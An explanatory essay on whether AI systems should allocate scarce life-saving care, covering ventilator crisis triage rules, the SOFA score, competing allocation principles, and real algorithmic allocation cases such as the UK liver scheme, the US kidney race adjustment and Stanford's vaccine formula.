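# Should AI systems decide who gets life-saving care in a health emergency?

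## What decisions are at issue, and what would it mean for a machine to make them?

Triage is the sorting of patients by priority for treatment. Ordinary triage sets the order of care, so an emergency department treats a patient with a suspected heart attack before one with a sprained wrist. When a pandemic or disaster leaves too few ventilators (machines that breathe for a patient), intensive care beds, drugs or staff for everyone who needs them to survive, hospitals turn to crisis triage, which also decides who goes without. Each choice about who receives a scarce resource is called an allocation decision.

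Doctors and officials make these decisions now, mostly under written rules and often with the help of a points score. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems should take over some or all of the work depends a good deal on what the work involves. The rules that hospitals and governments wrote for pandemics describe it in detail.

### The ventilator shortages of 2020

Italy entered the Covid-19 pandemic with 5,090 intensive care beds, or 8.42 for every 100,000 people, according to Vergano, Bertolini and colleagues (2020) in *Clinical ethics recommendations for the allocation of intensive care treatments*. Lombardy was the first Western region that the virus overwhelmed. According to *When Outcomes Diverge*, a study of patients there, need exceeded the supply of beds by at least 50% at the peak, when about 1,500 patients required mechanical ventilation. The Italian society of intensive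 care doctors accepted in its recommendations that hospitals might have to set an age limit for admission, to keep beds for people with better odds of survival and more years ahead of them. An Italian nurse in the interview study *End of life care during the COVID‐19 pandemic* remembered a man who died fully conscious under a breathing helmet because intensive care had no place for someone of his age. Participants from Austria and Germany described no such cases, since their institutions never needed to triage.

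New York City came close to formal ventilator rationing in the spring of 2020. In *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) studied the records of one hospital system that had 263 ventilators before the pandemic. If it had started rationing once 95% of them were in use, the crisis would have begun on March 31, 2020, lasted about 15 days and covered 674 patients. All of those patients in fact got a ventilator, and the paper reports only one case of ventilator rationing in the whole city that spring. Hospitals had found extra capacity, partly by postponing operations that need ventilators, as Han and Koch (2020) note in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*. American hospitals have therefore planned for formal crisis triage much more than they have practised it, and a lot of the evidence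 on how the rules would perform comes from simulation.

### How crisis standards of care work

Crisis standards of care are official rules that replace the normal standards when an emergency exhausts resources. They include rules on who gets those resources. A fairly full example is the University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care* (2020), which six medical campuses wrote together. It uses a three-step scale from the US National Academy of Medicine. Conventional care is everyday care. In contingency care, demand begins to exceed supply and staff improvise, but patients still get functionally equivalent care. Crisis care starts when staff can no longer provide equivalent care.

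Under the California rules, a regional health authority, or in some circumstances a hospital administrator, declares a crisis, rather than a doctor at the bedside. Triage teams start scoring patients a little earlier, when a hospital is at 80 to 90% above its normal capacity, and the working group suggested that they continue until 30% of ventilators are idle.

The central figure is the triage officer, ideally a senior doctor with critical care experience who is not treating the patients. Another clinician and an administrator who gathers data work with the officer. The officer scores everyone who needs the scarce resource, including people whose illness is unrelated to the pandemic, while each patient's own doctor continues to act for the patient. New York State's 2015 guidelines, as Han and Koch describe them, separate the roles further, so that the officer or committee has no direct contact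 with the patient and works from data the treating doctor supplies.

A treating doctor in California can appeal, and a review committee should answer within about 30 minutes. The only grounds for appeal are that the team didn't follow the policy or got the score wrong, so nobody can appeal against the policy itself.

The officer's job continues after a patient gets a ventilator. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes front-end triage, which decides who first receives a ventilator, from back-end triage, in which the team reassesses patients at intervals and may withdraw the ventilator to give it to someone else. In California, the team reassesses patients every 72 hours, and the review committee must look at each proposed withdrawal. In New York, the team reassesses them at 48 and 120 hours and then every 48 hours, and a patient must show improvement to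 keep the ventilator.

German practice leaves more to judgement. *Decisions on the allocation of intensive care resources* (Marckmann, Neitzke and colleagues, 2020) sets out the recommendations of eight medical and ethics societies. Two experienced intensive care doctors and, if possible, a nurse should decide together, preferably by consensus. They should consider the patient's current illness, chronic conditions, frailty and any useful score to form an overall judgement of the chance of survival, and no diagnosis should automatically rule a patient out.

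This is how allocation is planned, but ASPR TRACIE, the US health department's information service on emergency preparedness, reports that many providers ended up making allocation decisions with no clinical or institutional support. Any comparison between a machine and a triage committee has to allow for the possibility that the committee never meets.

### How a patient becomes a number

Nearly all the crisis strategies that Walsh and colleagues reviewed for their 2026 paper rely on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA score. According to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, European intensive care specialists devised it at a meeting in Versailles in 1994 and published it in 1996. It gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, circulation, liver, kidneys and brain), so the total runs from 0 to 24, with higher scores indicating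 worse organ function.

This example scores an invented patient using the thresholds in *Older age and post-traumatic organ failure*, a study of trauma patients. She is on a ventilator, and the ratio of the oxygen pressure in her blood to the share of oxygen in the air she breathes is 150, for 3 points. Healthy lungs give a ratio of 400 or more, for no points. Her platelets, which help blood to clot, are at 120,000 per cubic millimetre, for 1 point. She needs a low dose of a drug to keep up her blood pressure, for 2 points. Her creatinine, a waste product that builds up when kidneys fail, is 2.5 milligrams per decilitre, for 2 points. Her liver readings are normal and she is alert, which adds no points, so her total score is 8.

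Expert groups in New York and California both used the SOFA score but drew the lines between priority groups in different places. In New York, a score below 7 puts a patient in the red group, which has the highest priority for ventilators, and a score from 8 to 11 puts her in yellow, the intermediate group. This patient is yellow. The California rules first convert SOFA scores to a shorter scale, on which 6 to 9 counts as 2 points, then add 2 points for a major chronic condition or 4 for a severely life-limiting one. Totals of 1 to 3 are red, so the same patient is red in California. If she also had symptomatic heart failure, she would have 4 points there and drop to orange. In New York, a chronic condition counts against a patient only if it means immediate or near-immediate death even with aggressive treatment.

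The score was an odd choice for this job. Its designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to forecast death, as Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*. It is only moderately good at distinguishing patients who will die from those who will survive. It also needs laboratory results that busy hospitals may not have. Standard practice, according to *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, is to count a missing value as normal, so a patient whose liver has not been tested may look healthier than she is.

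*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) updated the score for the first time in 30 years, drawing on 3.34 million patient encounters in nine countries. It kept the six organs and the 0 to 4 scale but changed some of the measurements and thresholds. Such an update is routine in research, but a hospital that used the score for triage and switched to the new version during a crisis would change some patients' priority even though their health had not changed. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis* found that the new score was higher than the old one for 11% of patients and lower for others.

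### One ventilator, three patients

A triage team can use a points score to compare how sick patients are, but not to decide what goal to pursue in allocating ventilators. There are several serious answers to that question.

Most Covid-19 rules aimed to save the most lives, which means giving the resource to whoever is most likely to survive because of it. New York and California both count only survival of the present illness. An alternative is to save the most life-years, so that a survivor with forty years ahead counts for more than one with five. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* reports that writers of American protocols widely rejected that aim. However, the American Medical Association's ethics code accepts anticipated duration of benefit as a criterion, along with urgency and likelihood of benefit, while barring social worth. The Italian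 recommendations also allowed life expectancy to be considered.

Giving priority to the worst off can mean favoring the sickest patients or favoring those who have lived the fewest years. The second approach is often called "fair innings" and holds that everyone should have the chance to pass through the stages of a life. California's working group considered using it to break ties but decided against it, citing ethical problems and a possible conflict with the law.

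A lottery gives everyone in need the same chance. Walsh and colleagues (2026) report that its defenders appeal to the moral equality of patients and the impartiality of the draw. First come, first served is simple to run and close to what hospitals do in normal times, but it ignores who will survive and favours people who live near a hospital, have good information and trust doctors. *Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage* (Joebges and Biller-Andorno, 2020) compared guidelines from six European countries and found none that argued for either method. New York and California use lotteries only among patients whom the score has placed in the same group.

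Suppose one ventilator is free and three patients will die without it. In this invented example, A is 35, has a 40% chance of survival on the ventilator and would gain 45 years by surviving. B is 60, with a 70% chance and 20 years to gain. C is 75, with an 80% chance and 8 years to gain. Multiplying chance by years gives the expected life-years: 18 for A, 14 for B and 6.4 for C.

| Rule | Who gets the ventilator | Expected survivors | Expected life-years |
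|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives | C | 0.80 | 6.4 |
| Most life-years | A | 0.40 | 18 |
| Most life-years, counting no more than 10 per patient | B | 0.70 | 14 |
| Priority to whoever has lived least | A | 0.40 | 18 |
| Lottery | A, B or C, a third each | 0.63 | 12.8 |
| First come, first served | Whoever arrived first | 0.40 to 0.80 | 6.4 to 18 |

B does not come first under either of the pure maximising rules, but does if the rule counts years only up to a ceiling of ten. B then scores 7, against 6.4 for C and 4 for A. B still comes first with any ceiling up to thirty-four years. So each patient comes first under some rule that a reasonable committee might adopt, even though every row of the table uses the same three forecasts.

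A decision therefore requires more than a prediction. "B has a 70% chance of survival" is a factual claim that a model can get right or wrong. To conclude that B should have the ventilator, we also need a premise about what matters, which patient records can't supply. Better forecasts can change who is chosen. If C's true chance were 65%, for example, the most-lives rule would pick B. But even a perfect forecast would not settle who should get the ventilator. If it were certain that A and C would live and B would die, the most-lives rule could not choose between A and C, even though one has 45 years to gain and the other has 8.

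Real protocols deliberately limit comparisons between patients. The California group judged that a one-point difference in SOFA score is a poor guide to survival, so it told teams to treat everyone within a colour group as equal. A team that put B and C in the same group would draw lots between them and ignore the ten-point gap. New York forbids triage officers from comparing patients with one another at all, out of concern that doing so would introduce bias. Where to draw the lines between groups, and whether to compare patients at all, are again choices about values, although they look technical.

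### Between patients, across hospitals, between countries

The choice among A, B and C is an allocation between patients, and this kind of choice dominates the ethical literature. Whether it arises usually depends on earlier decisions by other people. If one hospital has ten patients for eight ventilators and its neighbour has five patients for eight, moving two machines lets every patient have one. The German recommendations require a search for places in surrounding hospitals before any triage begins. The California group wanted its campuses to pool information on unused equipment, since the virus might peak in different parts of the state at different times. ASPR TRACIE recommends regional centres that spread patients across hospitals.

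Allocation across hospitals relies on forecasts of demand and affects groups of patients who can't yet be identified. It happens over days, while a bedside decision may take minutes. Errors are harder to see, because a patient who dies in a hospital that received too few ventilators seems to have died only of the disease. The advantages of a computer are also most plausible here, since no one person can track every ventilator and admission in a region.

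Decisions about allocation between countries, such as how to share vaccines in a pandemic, put the most lives at stake, and who has the authority to make them is least settled. A government or health system can enforce the rules that a hospital's triage officer works under, but nobody can enforce rules on sovereign states in the same way.

### Four kinds of system

Joebges and Biller-Andorno wrote in May 2020 that it would be interesting to see whether AI could assist with triage. "AI" can mean at least four different things here.

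A fixed formula is a set of rules that people wrote down in full, such as the SOFA score and the colour groups. Anyone with the patient's chart can check the result by hand. Lobo and colleagues say that the new version of the score lends itself to automatic calculation from electronic records. Turning such rules into code still takes judgment, though. On first assessment, New York's guidelines assign a colour to scores below 7 and to scores of 8 or more, but not to a score of exactly 7. Walsh and colleagues put those patients in red when they programmed the rules for their 2023 simulation. For the 2026 paper, they listed several criteria as impossible to put into operation, including California's entry for metastatic cancer with an expected survival of a year or less despite treatment. A triage officer can decide unclear cases as they arise, but a programmer has to decide beforehand how to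 treat them for every patient, or leave the criterion out.

A learned predictor is a model that returns a probability, such as the 40, 70 and 80% in the example. People choose the data and the outcome to predict, but the model's weights are calculated from the records of past patients. It may be more accurate than a formula, but it is usually harder to check. Someone still has to set a rule for allocating care based on its predictions.

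An optimiser searches possible allocations for the one that best meets a stated goal within stated limits. It can account for things that a ranking of patients misses, especially time. According to the California rules, a Covid-19 patient may need a ventilator for 21 days or longer. Suppose C would need one for 21 days, while three other patients, arriving a week apart, would each need it for seven days and have a 60% chance of survival with it. Giving the ventilator to C saves 0.8 lives on average, and giving it to the other three in turn saves 1.8. The optimiser therefore turns C away, although a bedside ranking with the same goal of saving the most lives puts C first. Whether that is fair to C is debatable (the American Medical Association allows the amount of resources a treatment needs to count only "in limited circumstances"). Someone has to write down the optimiser's goal, so others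 can read it and object.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, is trained on text and answers questions in words. A doctor could describe A, B and C in ordinary prose and get back a name and a paragraph of reasons. An LLM is the most flexible of the four because it could make sense of a messy case history that no formula covers. Its rule is also the hardest to find, since no line of its code fixes how much a year of life counts against a chance of survival. The answer depends on the model's training and the wording of the question, and the stated reasons may not be what produced it.

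Hospitals could combine these systems. An LLM might read the notes and fill in the SOFA score, a predictor might turn the score and other data into a probability, and an optimiser might assign the machines. An objection to one component does not necessarily apply to the others.

### How much to hand over

Any of these systems can have more or less power over the outcome. Suppose a hospital's system favours C.

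At the lowest degree of automation, the system gives the triage team survival estimates for three patients, and the team decides how to use the estimates. At the next degree, the system recommends giving the ventilator to patient C, but nothing happens until the team acts. Both are decision support, meaning software that advises a person who then decides. With a default and override, patient C gets the ventilator unless somebody intervenes within a set time. In a decision without review, patient C gets the ventilator and people learn of it afterwards, if at all.

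Delegation means letting a system's output take effect without a person judging the individual case. This always happens when the system decides without review. When staff can override the system's default, it happens in every case that nobody checks, which might be a few or nearly all, depending on how many staff there are and how tired they are.

The number of decisions alone would not force hospitals to the far end of this scale. In the New York simulation, the hospital system had to ration 29 ventilators on the worst day of the crisis. A team of people could make those decisions in a day, though the work would be dreadful.

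How big a change delegation would be depends on which human process it replaces. The California rules tell the triage officer to apply the allocation criteria uniformly and to let almost nothing else affect the result, and New York's officer sees only data. If software did the same arithmetic on the same data, the ranking would seldom differ. But the process would lose the person who notices that a chart is wrong or decides whether a patient's heart failure counts as major or severe, and who signs the result. Under the California rules, the officer also enters a do-not-resuscitate order for any patient whose priority falls below the cut-off for intensive care. In Germany, two doctors and a nurse reach an overall judgement and try to agree on it, so software that made the decision would replace nearly the whole procedure.

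## Where do algorithms already decide who gets life-saving care?

Donated organs run short every year, and national organ services have used software to allocate them for decades. American hospitals planned for ventilator triage in 2020 but hardly used it, so organ allocation provides more evidence of what happens when a formula, rather than doctors, ranks patients. The United Kingdom's liver scheme is the most useful example because its formula tries to predict how much each patient would gain, and because patients and doctors have argued publicly about the results.

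### How the UK shares out livers

On 31 March 2025, 781 people were on the UK liver transplant list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation. Until 2018, NHSBT offered each liver to a transplant centre by geography, and the centre's doctors chose among their own patients, mainly by how badly each needed it. A patient's chances therefore depended partly on who else was on the same centre's list.

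In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant began offering many livers to named patients from a single national list. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as gaining more years of life from the available livers and reducing the number of people who die waiting.

A patient's place in the order depends on the Transplant Benefit Score, which the software recalculates for each liver. It uses 21 facts about the patient, such as age and type of disease, and seven about the donor. One statistical model estimates how long the patient would survive on the waiting list without a transplant, and a second estimates how long they would survive with this liver. Both estimates cover only the next five years. The score is the second estimate minus the first, and the patient with the highest score is offered the liver.

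Doctors can, and often do, decline a liver on a patient's behalf, and it is then offered to the next person on the list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) records one patient who received 34 offers. But doctors cannot move anyone up the list. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the scheme had no override for physicians and no appeals process. The ranking is therefore delegated to the algorithm, even though a surgeon still decides whether to accept the organ.

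The algorithm does not allocate every liver. The most urgent patients come before those on the scored list, in order of waiting time. The scheme covers livers from donors who have died of brain death, while a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped still goes to a transplant centre, which picks the patient. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, UK hospitals carried out 4,924 transplants from brain-dead donors, and roughly half of those livers went to patients selected by score.

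NHSBT also switched off the ranking, the national scheme in Britain that comes closest to automated triage, during the first wave of Covid-19. From 27 March to 9 July 2020, it went back to doctors' judgement and let centres give a liver to any clinically urgent patient, not just the named one.

The score uses two models learned from data to make predictions, and a fixed formula then subtracts one prediction from the other and ranks the results. Whether to call the whole system AI is partly a matter of taste. Narayanan and colleagues do, because it comes from a data-driven process and is too complex for a doctor or patient to work through mentally. A commenter on their essay objected that survival regression is an old technique and that NHSBT's previous severity score was also statistical. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* confirms the second point, since researchers derived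 that earlier score from the survival of patients on the UK list.

NHSBT's statisticians chose the objective with its Liver Advisory Group, the committee that writes liver allocation policy. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes simulations of three ways of ranking patients: by survival without a transplant, by survival after one, and by the difference between the two. The statisticians and the committee compared the simulations on deaths among waiting patients and on years of life, and chose to rank patients by the difference.

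### Two patients and a five-year horizon

The five-year limit makes this scheme favour older people, even though ranking people by the years they stand to gain should favour the young.

Anna and Brian are two invented patients with failing livers. Anna is 30. She would live another three years on average without a transplant and another 30 with one. Brian is 65. He would live nine months without a transplant and 12 years with one. Over their whole lives, a transplant would gain Anna 27 years and Brian a little over 11.

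To work out a five-year score, we can assume for simplicity that each patient's risk of death stays constant. Someone with an average of *m* years left can then expect to live for *m* × (1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)) of the next *T* years. Anna can expect to live for 4.6 of the next five years with a transplant and 2.4 without one, so her gain is 2.2 years. Brian can expect 4.1 years with a transplant and 0.75 without, so his gain is 3.3 years and he gets the liver.

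| Horizon | Anna's gain in years | Brian's gain in years | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.2 | 3.3 | Brian |
| 10 years | 5.6 | 6.0 | Brian |
| 15 years | 8.8 | 7.8 | Anna |
| Whole life | 27 | 11.3 | Anna |

Anna can't close the gap by being a better candidate for surgery, because even a transplant that guaranteed her all five years would gain her only 2.6 years. To overtake Brian, she would have to get much sicker, with her outlook without a transplant shrinking from three years to about 15 months. A somewhat longer horizon wouldn't have helped her either, because on these numbers she overtakes him only between the eleventh and twelfth year.

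Real patients show the same pattern. In a study published in 2024, researchers calculated the score from synthetic donor data and the records of 1,808 people whom the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. By the standard measures, patients aged 60 and over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49. The model predicted that both groups would live for about 1,600 days of the next five years with a transplant. Without one, it predicted a median of 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger group. The older patients' median score was therefore nearly twice as high, at 1,317 against 706.

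Narayanan and colleagues point out that estimates of survival after a transplant hardly affect the ranking if they are about the same for nearly everyone. The score then mostly measures how soon a patient will die without a new liver, which doctors under the old system already tried to judge. The new scheme's main advance was supposed to be predicting the benefit of a transplant.

The developers settled on five years because they lacked longer follow-up data. Such compromises are common in statistics, and this one would have done little harm in a research paper. But in an allocation rule, it meant that years of life after the fifth were not counted.

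### Who noticed

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group told the developers through the official consultation that a five-year cap would understate how much younger patients stood to gain. Narayanan and colleagues quote the submission but could not establish why the developers did not act on it. In their reading, a 2024 paper about the score discussed the cap as a limitation but did not mention its effect on younger patients.

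The public learned of it largely through Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had joined the list in July 2021 and whose story the Financial Times published in November 2023. She had found out by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She then found a web application, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, that calculates the score. By entering details for different patients, she could see how age affected the result.

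So the formula was not strictly secret, because a determined academic could rebuild it. But the people whose lives depended on it couldn't readily see their own scores, and the published list of 28 inputs didn't help. The list included age, for example, but didn't show whether being older would raise or lower a patient's score. Readers could work that out only if they knew what the model predicted and over what period, or if they tried the model themselves.

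Attia, Rowe and colleagues, including Harrison, explained a second fault in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), a letter to The Lancet. They added liver cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. This made the patients less likely to be offered a transplant, because the model predicted that they would survive longer without one if they had cancer. For a small tumour, the predicted survival roughly doubled.

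The statisticians had fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different groups of people. Each model could look reasonable by itself. Only when somebody ran the same patient through both did it become clear that having a tumour, absurdly, improved the patient's predicted prospects. A doctor comparing two patients side by side would probably have rejected that result, but no doctor was making the comparison. During the scheme's first three years, excluding the Covid-19 suspension, patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the score, and they were 1.58 times as likely as other patients to leave the list because they had died or become too ill.

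NHSBT recalculated the score's weights in October 2022, four and a half years after the launch. It had removed a different fault after only eight days. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change that affected how many patients appeared on the liver list's matching runs. A fault like that can show up as soon as staff compare a list with the previous week's, whereas the cancer and age effects came from software working as its designers had specified.

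### NHS Blood and Transplant's defence

In BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* (2023), NHSBT's chief nurse, Olive McGowan, responded to the complaints by saying that the service must prevent deaths on the waiting list and give livers to those most in need. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that doctors constantly monitored the algorithm and could change it, but that any adjustment favouring one group would disadvantage another.

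Their case is better than the headlines suggested. Without a transplant, Brian will probably die within a year, while Anna can probably wait for the next liver. If the aim is to minimise deaths on the waiting list, Brian should go first, and a doctor at the bedside might well agree. Under the old system, patients aged 26 to 39 already waited about 40 days longer than the over-60s, and by 2023 the difference was 156 days. The "four times" in the BBC's headline fits the growth of this gap better than the wait itself. After the change, death rates on the waiting list evened out between age groups, which suggests that the old system had been failing older patients.

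But McGowan was defending only one of the scheme's two stated aims. The other was to gain more years of life, and on that measure Anna should usually come first. Her wait is also less safe than her score suggests. The transplant surgeon Nigel Heaton told the BBC that his younger patients deteriorate while they wait, which lowers the odds that a later transplant will succeed, and that some of them die. An organ service could reasonably put preventing imminent death ahead of gaining years of life, but here that priority resulted from the length of a dataset, and NHSBT had to defend it afterwards.

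Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and survival after transplant got no worse, according to NHSBT's own evaluation by Allen and colleagues. Narayanan and colleagues accept that deaths fell but doubt that predicting benefit explains it. NHSBT moved from regional to national sharing at the same time, which gave very sick patients in areas with few donors access to livers from elsewhere. A much simpler score might have achieved the same result.

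The results are less favourable over a longer period. In the years just before the scheme, 10 to 11% of adult patients on the non-emergency list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining. Since then, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12%. Most of that range is an improvement, but at least one year was worse than any in the earlier period. Covid-19 disrupted part of the record, and the supply of livers changes from year to year, so the comparison can't isolate the formula's effect.

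### What had changed by 2026

NHSBT set up a formal review, and in March 2025 the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), seven years after the launch, patient charities were still asking for independent experts to check the calculation and for NHSBT to share it in a form patients could follow. They also wanted a review of how much weight the score gives to age.

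PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in a patient's twenties or thirties. Its *NLOS*, a September 2025 reply to the review committee's draft report, gives the report's main recommendations. The committee proposed that a revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable. It wanted a simpler score based on need, possibly including quality of life, and a calculator that would let people work out their own priority. It also recommended an appeals process, which PSC Support wanted introduced immediately.

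The charity asked NHSBT to let centres keep choosing, for now, who receives a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped. Some doctors had used that freedom to compensate for the formula by helping patients who were stuck on the national list. This benefited patients whose centres noticed them, but it also hid some of the formula's harm and made outcomes depend on local habits, a dependence the national scheme was meant to end.

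Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* at the end of the year that the committee had finished and that implementation would follow. One of the committee's two leaders is Ian Rowe, a co-author of the Lancet letter on the cancer fault. Patients may still have a long wait. The patient group's warning about the horizon was by then ten years old, and PSC Support noted the draft report's finding that adjustments NHSBT's advisers had already agreed were still not in place after more than five years.

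### Race and the American kidney list

A much simpler calculation caused problems in American kidney allocation. More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, and national software matches about 15,000 of them a year with organs from deceased donors, according to Data & Society, a research institute. The software considers medical and logistical factors and, importantly, how long each person has waited. For an adult who is not on dialysis, waiting time can start to count when kidney function falls to 20 millilitres a minute, compared with the 100 or more that a healthy young adult might have.

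Laboratories usually estimate that figure from creatinine in the blood, using an equation that includes age and sex. For years the standard equations also multiplied the result if the patient was Black, by 1.159 in the 2009 version. The researchers who developed them had found that Black participants in their studies had, on average, more creatinine than other participants with the same measured kidney function.

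Suppose two patients are alike except for race, and the equation gives both of them 18 before the adjustment. The white patient qualifies, but the adjustment raises the Black patient's result to 20.9, so that patient's waiting time doesn't start. To qualify, a Black patient's unadjusted result had to fall to about 17.3, and that decline can take months or years. Researchers designed the multiplier to make a laboratory test accurate, not to allocate kidneys, and the transplant network set the threshold of 20 separately. The disadvantage arose from using the two together.

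The equation was a small statistical model, fitted to data once and then used everywhere as a fixed formula. Unlike with the liver score, anyone could see the race adjustment, and a patient with a calculator could undo it. Yet the adjustment had been in routine equations since 1999, and kidney specialists dropped it only after sustained pressure from medical students and doctors. In 2021, a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended an equation without race. The transplant network barred race-based estimates in July 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to identify the Black patients on their lists whom the old equation had delayed and apply to have their lost waiting time restored.

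By March 2024, the Associated Press reported, more than 14,000 people had regained an average of about two years of waiting-list time each. This remedy was unusually concrete because the network could use old laboratory results to calculate how much time each person had lost and restore it, though it could not help those who had died in the meantime.

The equations spared patients the 24-hour urine collection that doctors had used before, and they were more accurate than the creatinine level alone. A uniform threshold also leaves less room for favouritism than a doctor's judgement about who seems ready for a transplant. But uniformity also meant that every hospital using the equation made the same error.

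### Stanford's first vaccine doses

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a university hospital system in California, had about 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine for its first round, too few for all the staff who wanted one. A committee that included ethicists and infectious disease specialists devised a fixed formula, short enough to fit on one page. It gave employees points for their age, the rate of infection in their job and department, and categories in state guidance.

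Seven of Stanford's about 1,300 resident doctors made the list. Residents are qualified physicians still in specialist training, and they were treating Covid-19 patients throughout the hospital. According to ProPublica, a chief resident told colleagues that residents had lost out because they were young and because they rotate between departments, which left them with no fixed location to enter in the calculation. Some senior staff who had been working from home got a place.

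Points for age made sense, since older people were far more likely to die of the disease. The committee's mistake seems to have been using a department's infection rate to estimate contact with infected patients, which didn't work for doctors who belonged to no single department. A hospital manager who read the list before releasing it would have seen almost no residents on it.

The residents protested in the hospital on 18 December. A manager told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work right", blaming the software even though a committee had chosen all its rules. Stanford's leaders apologised the same day and promised to vaccinate the residents soon. MIT Technology Review published the formula within days, letting outsiders see how ordinary it was.

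No hospital had allocated this vaccine before, so Stanford had no earlier practice to improve on. Writing the rules down did at least stop senior doctors from putting their friends first, and it gave the residents something definite to object to. But a lottery among everyone who treated Covid-19 patients would have been easier to explain and would have included many more residents.

Stanford corrected its error in hours, while the British cancer fault took four and a half years to correct and the American kidney adjustment took more than two decades. The kidney fix required only deleting one multiplication and refitting the equation, so the difficulty of the repair doesn't explain the difference. Stanford's residents shared an employer and could compare notes on who had been invited and protest together in a lobby, whereas a patient waiting at home for a liver knows only that no one has called.

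## Would AI triage save more lives?

NHS Blood and Transplant could not show how many lives its liver predictions saved, because it began sharing livers nationally at the same time. Supporters of AI triage in emergencies make a larger claim, which rests on four premises:

1. A learned model predicts who will survive with a scarce resource better than today's scores and doctors do.
2. It produces an answer faster, and in an emergency delay costs lives.
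3. It applies the same rule to every patient, including the last one of a very long shift.
4. It can keep track of many hospitals at once, which no triage team can.

If all four hold, a health system that lets such a model decide should lose fewer patients than one that leaves the choice to people. Segal makes a similar argument in *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?* A program could update each patient's prognosis as results come in, and a uniform calculation would stop doctors from competing to exaggerate how ill their own patients are. But Segal says that nobody should rely on algorithms to ration care until the technology has matured substantially, since the argument assumes that they perform well.

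Software that only advises staff could bring most of the benefits of software that decides, provided that staff have time to read the advice and follow it when it is good. Evidence that a model predicts well is therefore a reason to use it, but it is a reason to let the model decide only where human review takes too long or makes the results worse.

### What a better ranking is worth

Suppose 100 patients need a ventilator and a hospital has 50. Half of the patients will survive only if they get one, and the other half will die either way, but nobody knows which patients are in which group. A lottery would save 25 people on average, and a perfect ranking would save 50. Any real method falls somewhere in between, depending on how many potential survivors it ranks in the top half of its list. If one model ranks 33 of them in the top half and a better model ranks 37 there, switching saves four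 more lives.

Researchers usually report a model's accuracy as an AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If each model's scores for the two kinds of patient form overlapping bell curves of equal width, then 33 survivors in the top half corresponds to an AUC of about 0.72, and 37 to about 0.82. An improvement of 0.1 is large for this field, and here it would save four more lives per hundred patients.

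On the same assumptions, the benefit shrinks as the hospital finds more ventilators:

| Ventilators for 100 patients | Saved by lottery | Saved by weaker model | Saved by better model | Gain from better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 33 | 37 | 4 |
| 70 | 35 | 42 | 45 | 3 |
| 90 | 45 | 48 | 49 | 1 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A hospital that kept the weaker model and found about nine more ventilators would save as many people as one that switched models. New York's hospitals stretched their capacity in 2020, and rationing hardly began.

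Hospitals can't always add enough beds, though. During its shortage, Lombardy had at most about 67 beds for every 100 patients, which is close to the second row of the table. If the example's assumptions held there, three lives in every hundred would be 45 of the roughly 1,500 people who needed ventilation at the peak. That is a serious number of lives, but much smaller than people would expect from talk of AI transforming triage.

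### How well the SOFA score predicted death

The SOFA score, which most American crisis rules depend on, predicted death poorly in Covid-19 patients. Raschke, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score*, tested it on 675 patients with Covid-19 pneumonia who needed a ventilator. Its AUC for death was 0.59, compared with 0.66 for age alone. In the invented hospital, a ranking with an AUC of 0.59 would save about 28 people, three more than a lottery.

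A likely reason is that Covid-19 attacked the lungs first. Everyone on a ventilator had failing lungs, and many had little else wrong yet, so their scores, which add up ratings for six organs, were often similar. Whatever the cause, a hospital following the rules would have turned people away because of differences in score that hardly predicted who would die.

That is a low bar for a learned model. Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, fitted a model to the records of about 35,000 British patients and simplified it into a points score called 4C. The score uses eight facts about a patient, including age, breathing rate, oxygen level and two blood tests. Its AUC for predicting death in hospital was 0.77 on about 22,000 later patients. The 15 older scores they tested on the same task had AUCs from 0.61 to 0.76.

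The difference between 0.77 and 0.59 is not a fair measure of the benefit of a data-driven model. The 4C patients included everyone admitted with Covid-19, many of them only moderately ill, and a mixed group is much easier to rank by risk than a group in which everybody needs a ventilator. A fair test would run both methods on the same critically ill patients. A data-driven model would probably beat SOFA on such a test, but by less than those figures suggest.

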